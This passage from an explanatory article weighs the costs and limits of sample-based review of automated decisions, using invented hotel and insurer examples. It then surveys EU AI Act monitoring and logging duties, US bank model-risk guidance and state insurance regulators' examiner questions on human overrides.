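Review may cost more than it saves. At 20 minutes a case, reading 400 cases once and 100 of them a second time takes about 167 hours, or roughly €4,200 at €25 an hour. If each of the estimated 280 harmful accepted decisions costs the hotel €40 in refunds, staff time and lost custom, and repairs prevent half of them, the hotel saves €5,600 a quarter. If the true number were 100, it would save only €2,000 a quarter, and the review would pay for itself only if the repairs lasted for several quarters.

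So the objection is sometimes right if we count only the hotel's own money, especially at a small hotel, which needs almost as large a sample as a big one for the same precision. A small hotel could read 60 cases a quarter and rely more on reports. But the calculation leaves out what the harm costs guests, and a company shouldn't ignore that merely because the guests pay for it.

A second objection is that sampling gives false comfort. Insurance Thought Leadership describes a hypothetical insurer that goes from making 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 after it introduces AI. The share that people review falls from 10 to 5 percent, but the insurer can still say that humans review its decisions.

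The second sample gives a more precise estimate because it has 250 cases instead of 100. If 5 percent of decisions are harmful, the margin of error falls from about 4 percentage points to less than 3. But the second sample protects customers much less. Reviewers would see about 5 of the 50 harmful decisions a week before the change and about 12 of the 250 harmful decisions a week afterwards, so the number nobody catches would rise from 45 to about 238. Sampling makes sense if an insurer uses it to find causes and repair them. If the insurer relies on the sample to protect individual customers, the objection is correct, and it needs checks on every decision that could do serious harm.

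Insurance Thought Leadership also argues that auditing outputs doesn't show who had the authority to decide. It recommends that an insurer first sort its decisions into those the machine may make, those on which it may only advise a named person, and those reserved for people. Suppose that at the invented hotel, only the general manager may agree to discounts for groups of more than 20 rooms, but the software has been offering them for a year. If every price was sensible, a reviewer who checked only prices would find nothing wrong.

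The hotel can close most of this gap by adding a question to the review form about who was entitled to make the decision and whether they made it. The sorting doesn't replace the sample. The hotel was entitled to let its software set the family rate, but families still ended up in rooms that were too small.

### What the law requires

European law will require companies to monitor high-risk AI systems after release. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the AI Act. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

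The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law. Organisations must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but that minimum is often too short for a sample audit. If someone books a room five months ahead and the reviewers wait until 30 days after the stay, the log may already be gone.

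According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules, including the logging requirement, apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), that a type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the new obligations until its design changes significantly. Neither article requires anyone to review a random sample of decisions or to find out what happened to people the system refused. The hotel's pricing software would probably not count as high-risk.

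US banks have guidance rather than binding rules. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current guidance in April 2026, replacing the 2011 version. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and setting thresholds for acceptable performance, but a bank that ignores it will not face criticism for that alone. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and has no provision on tracking overrides. It also defines model risk as possible adverse financial consequences, so a harm that affects only the customer could fall outside that definition. State bank supervisors released an AI framework for their examiners in September 2026, but Mondaq's *State Financial Regulators Release AI Supervisory Framework* describes the framework as discretionary.

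Insurance regulators pay more attention to overrides. *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that about half of US states have adopted at least part of a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators that wrote the bulletin, has also been testing a set of questions for examiners in 12 states. According to The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), examiners using the November draft would consider whether human reviewers have real authority to reverse a decision, whether they ever use it, and whether override rates show that the review works. They would also consider whether the people who validate a model are independent of its developers, and which changes lead to a new validation.

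These questions are optional for examiners, and the regulators planned to vote on the draft at their mid-November meeting. Connecticut may go further. Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, that the state wants insurers to keep testing the AI they use and to have a way to halt unauthorised actions.
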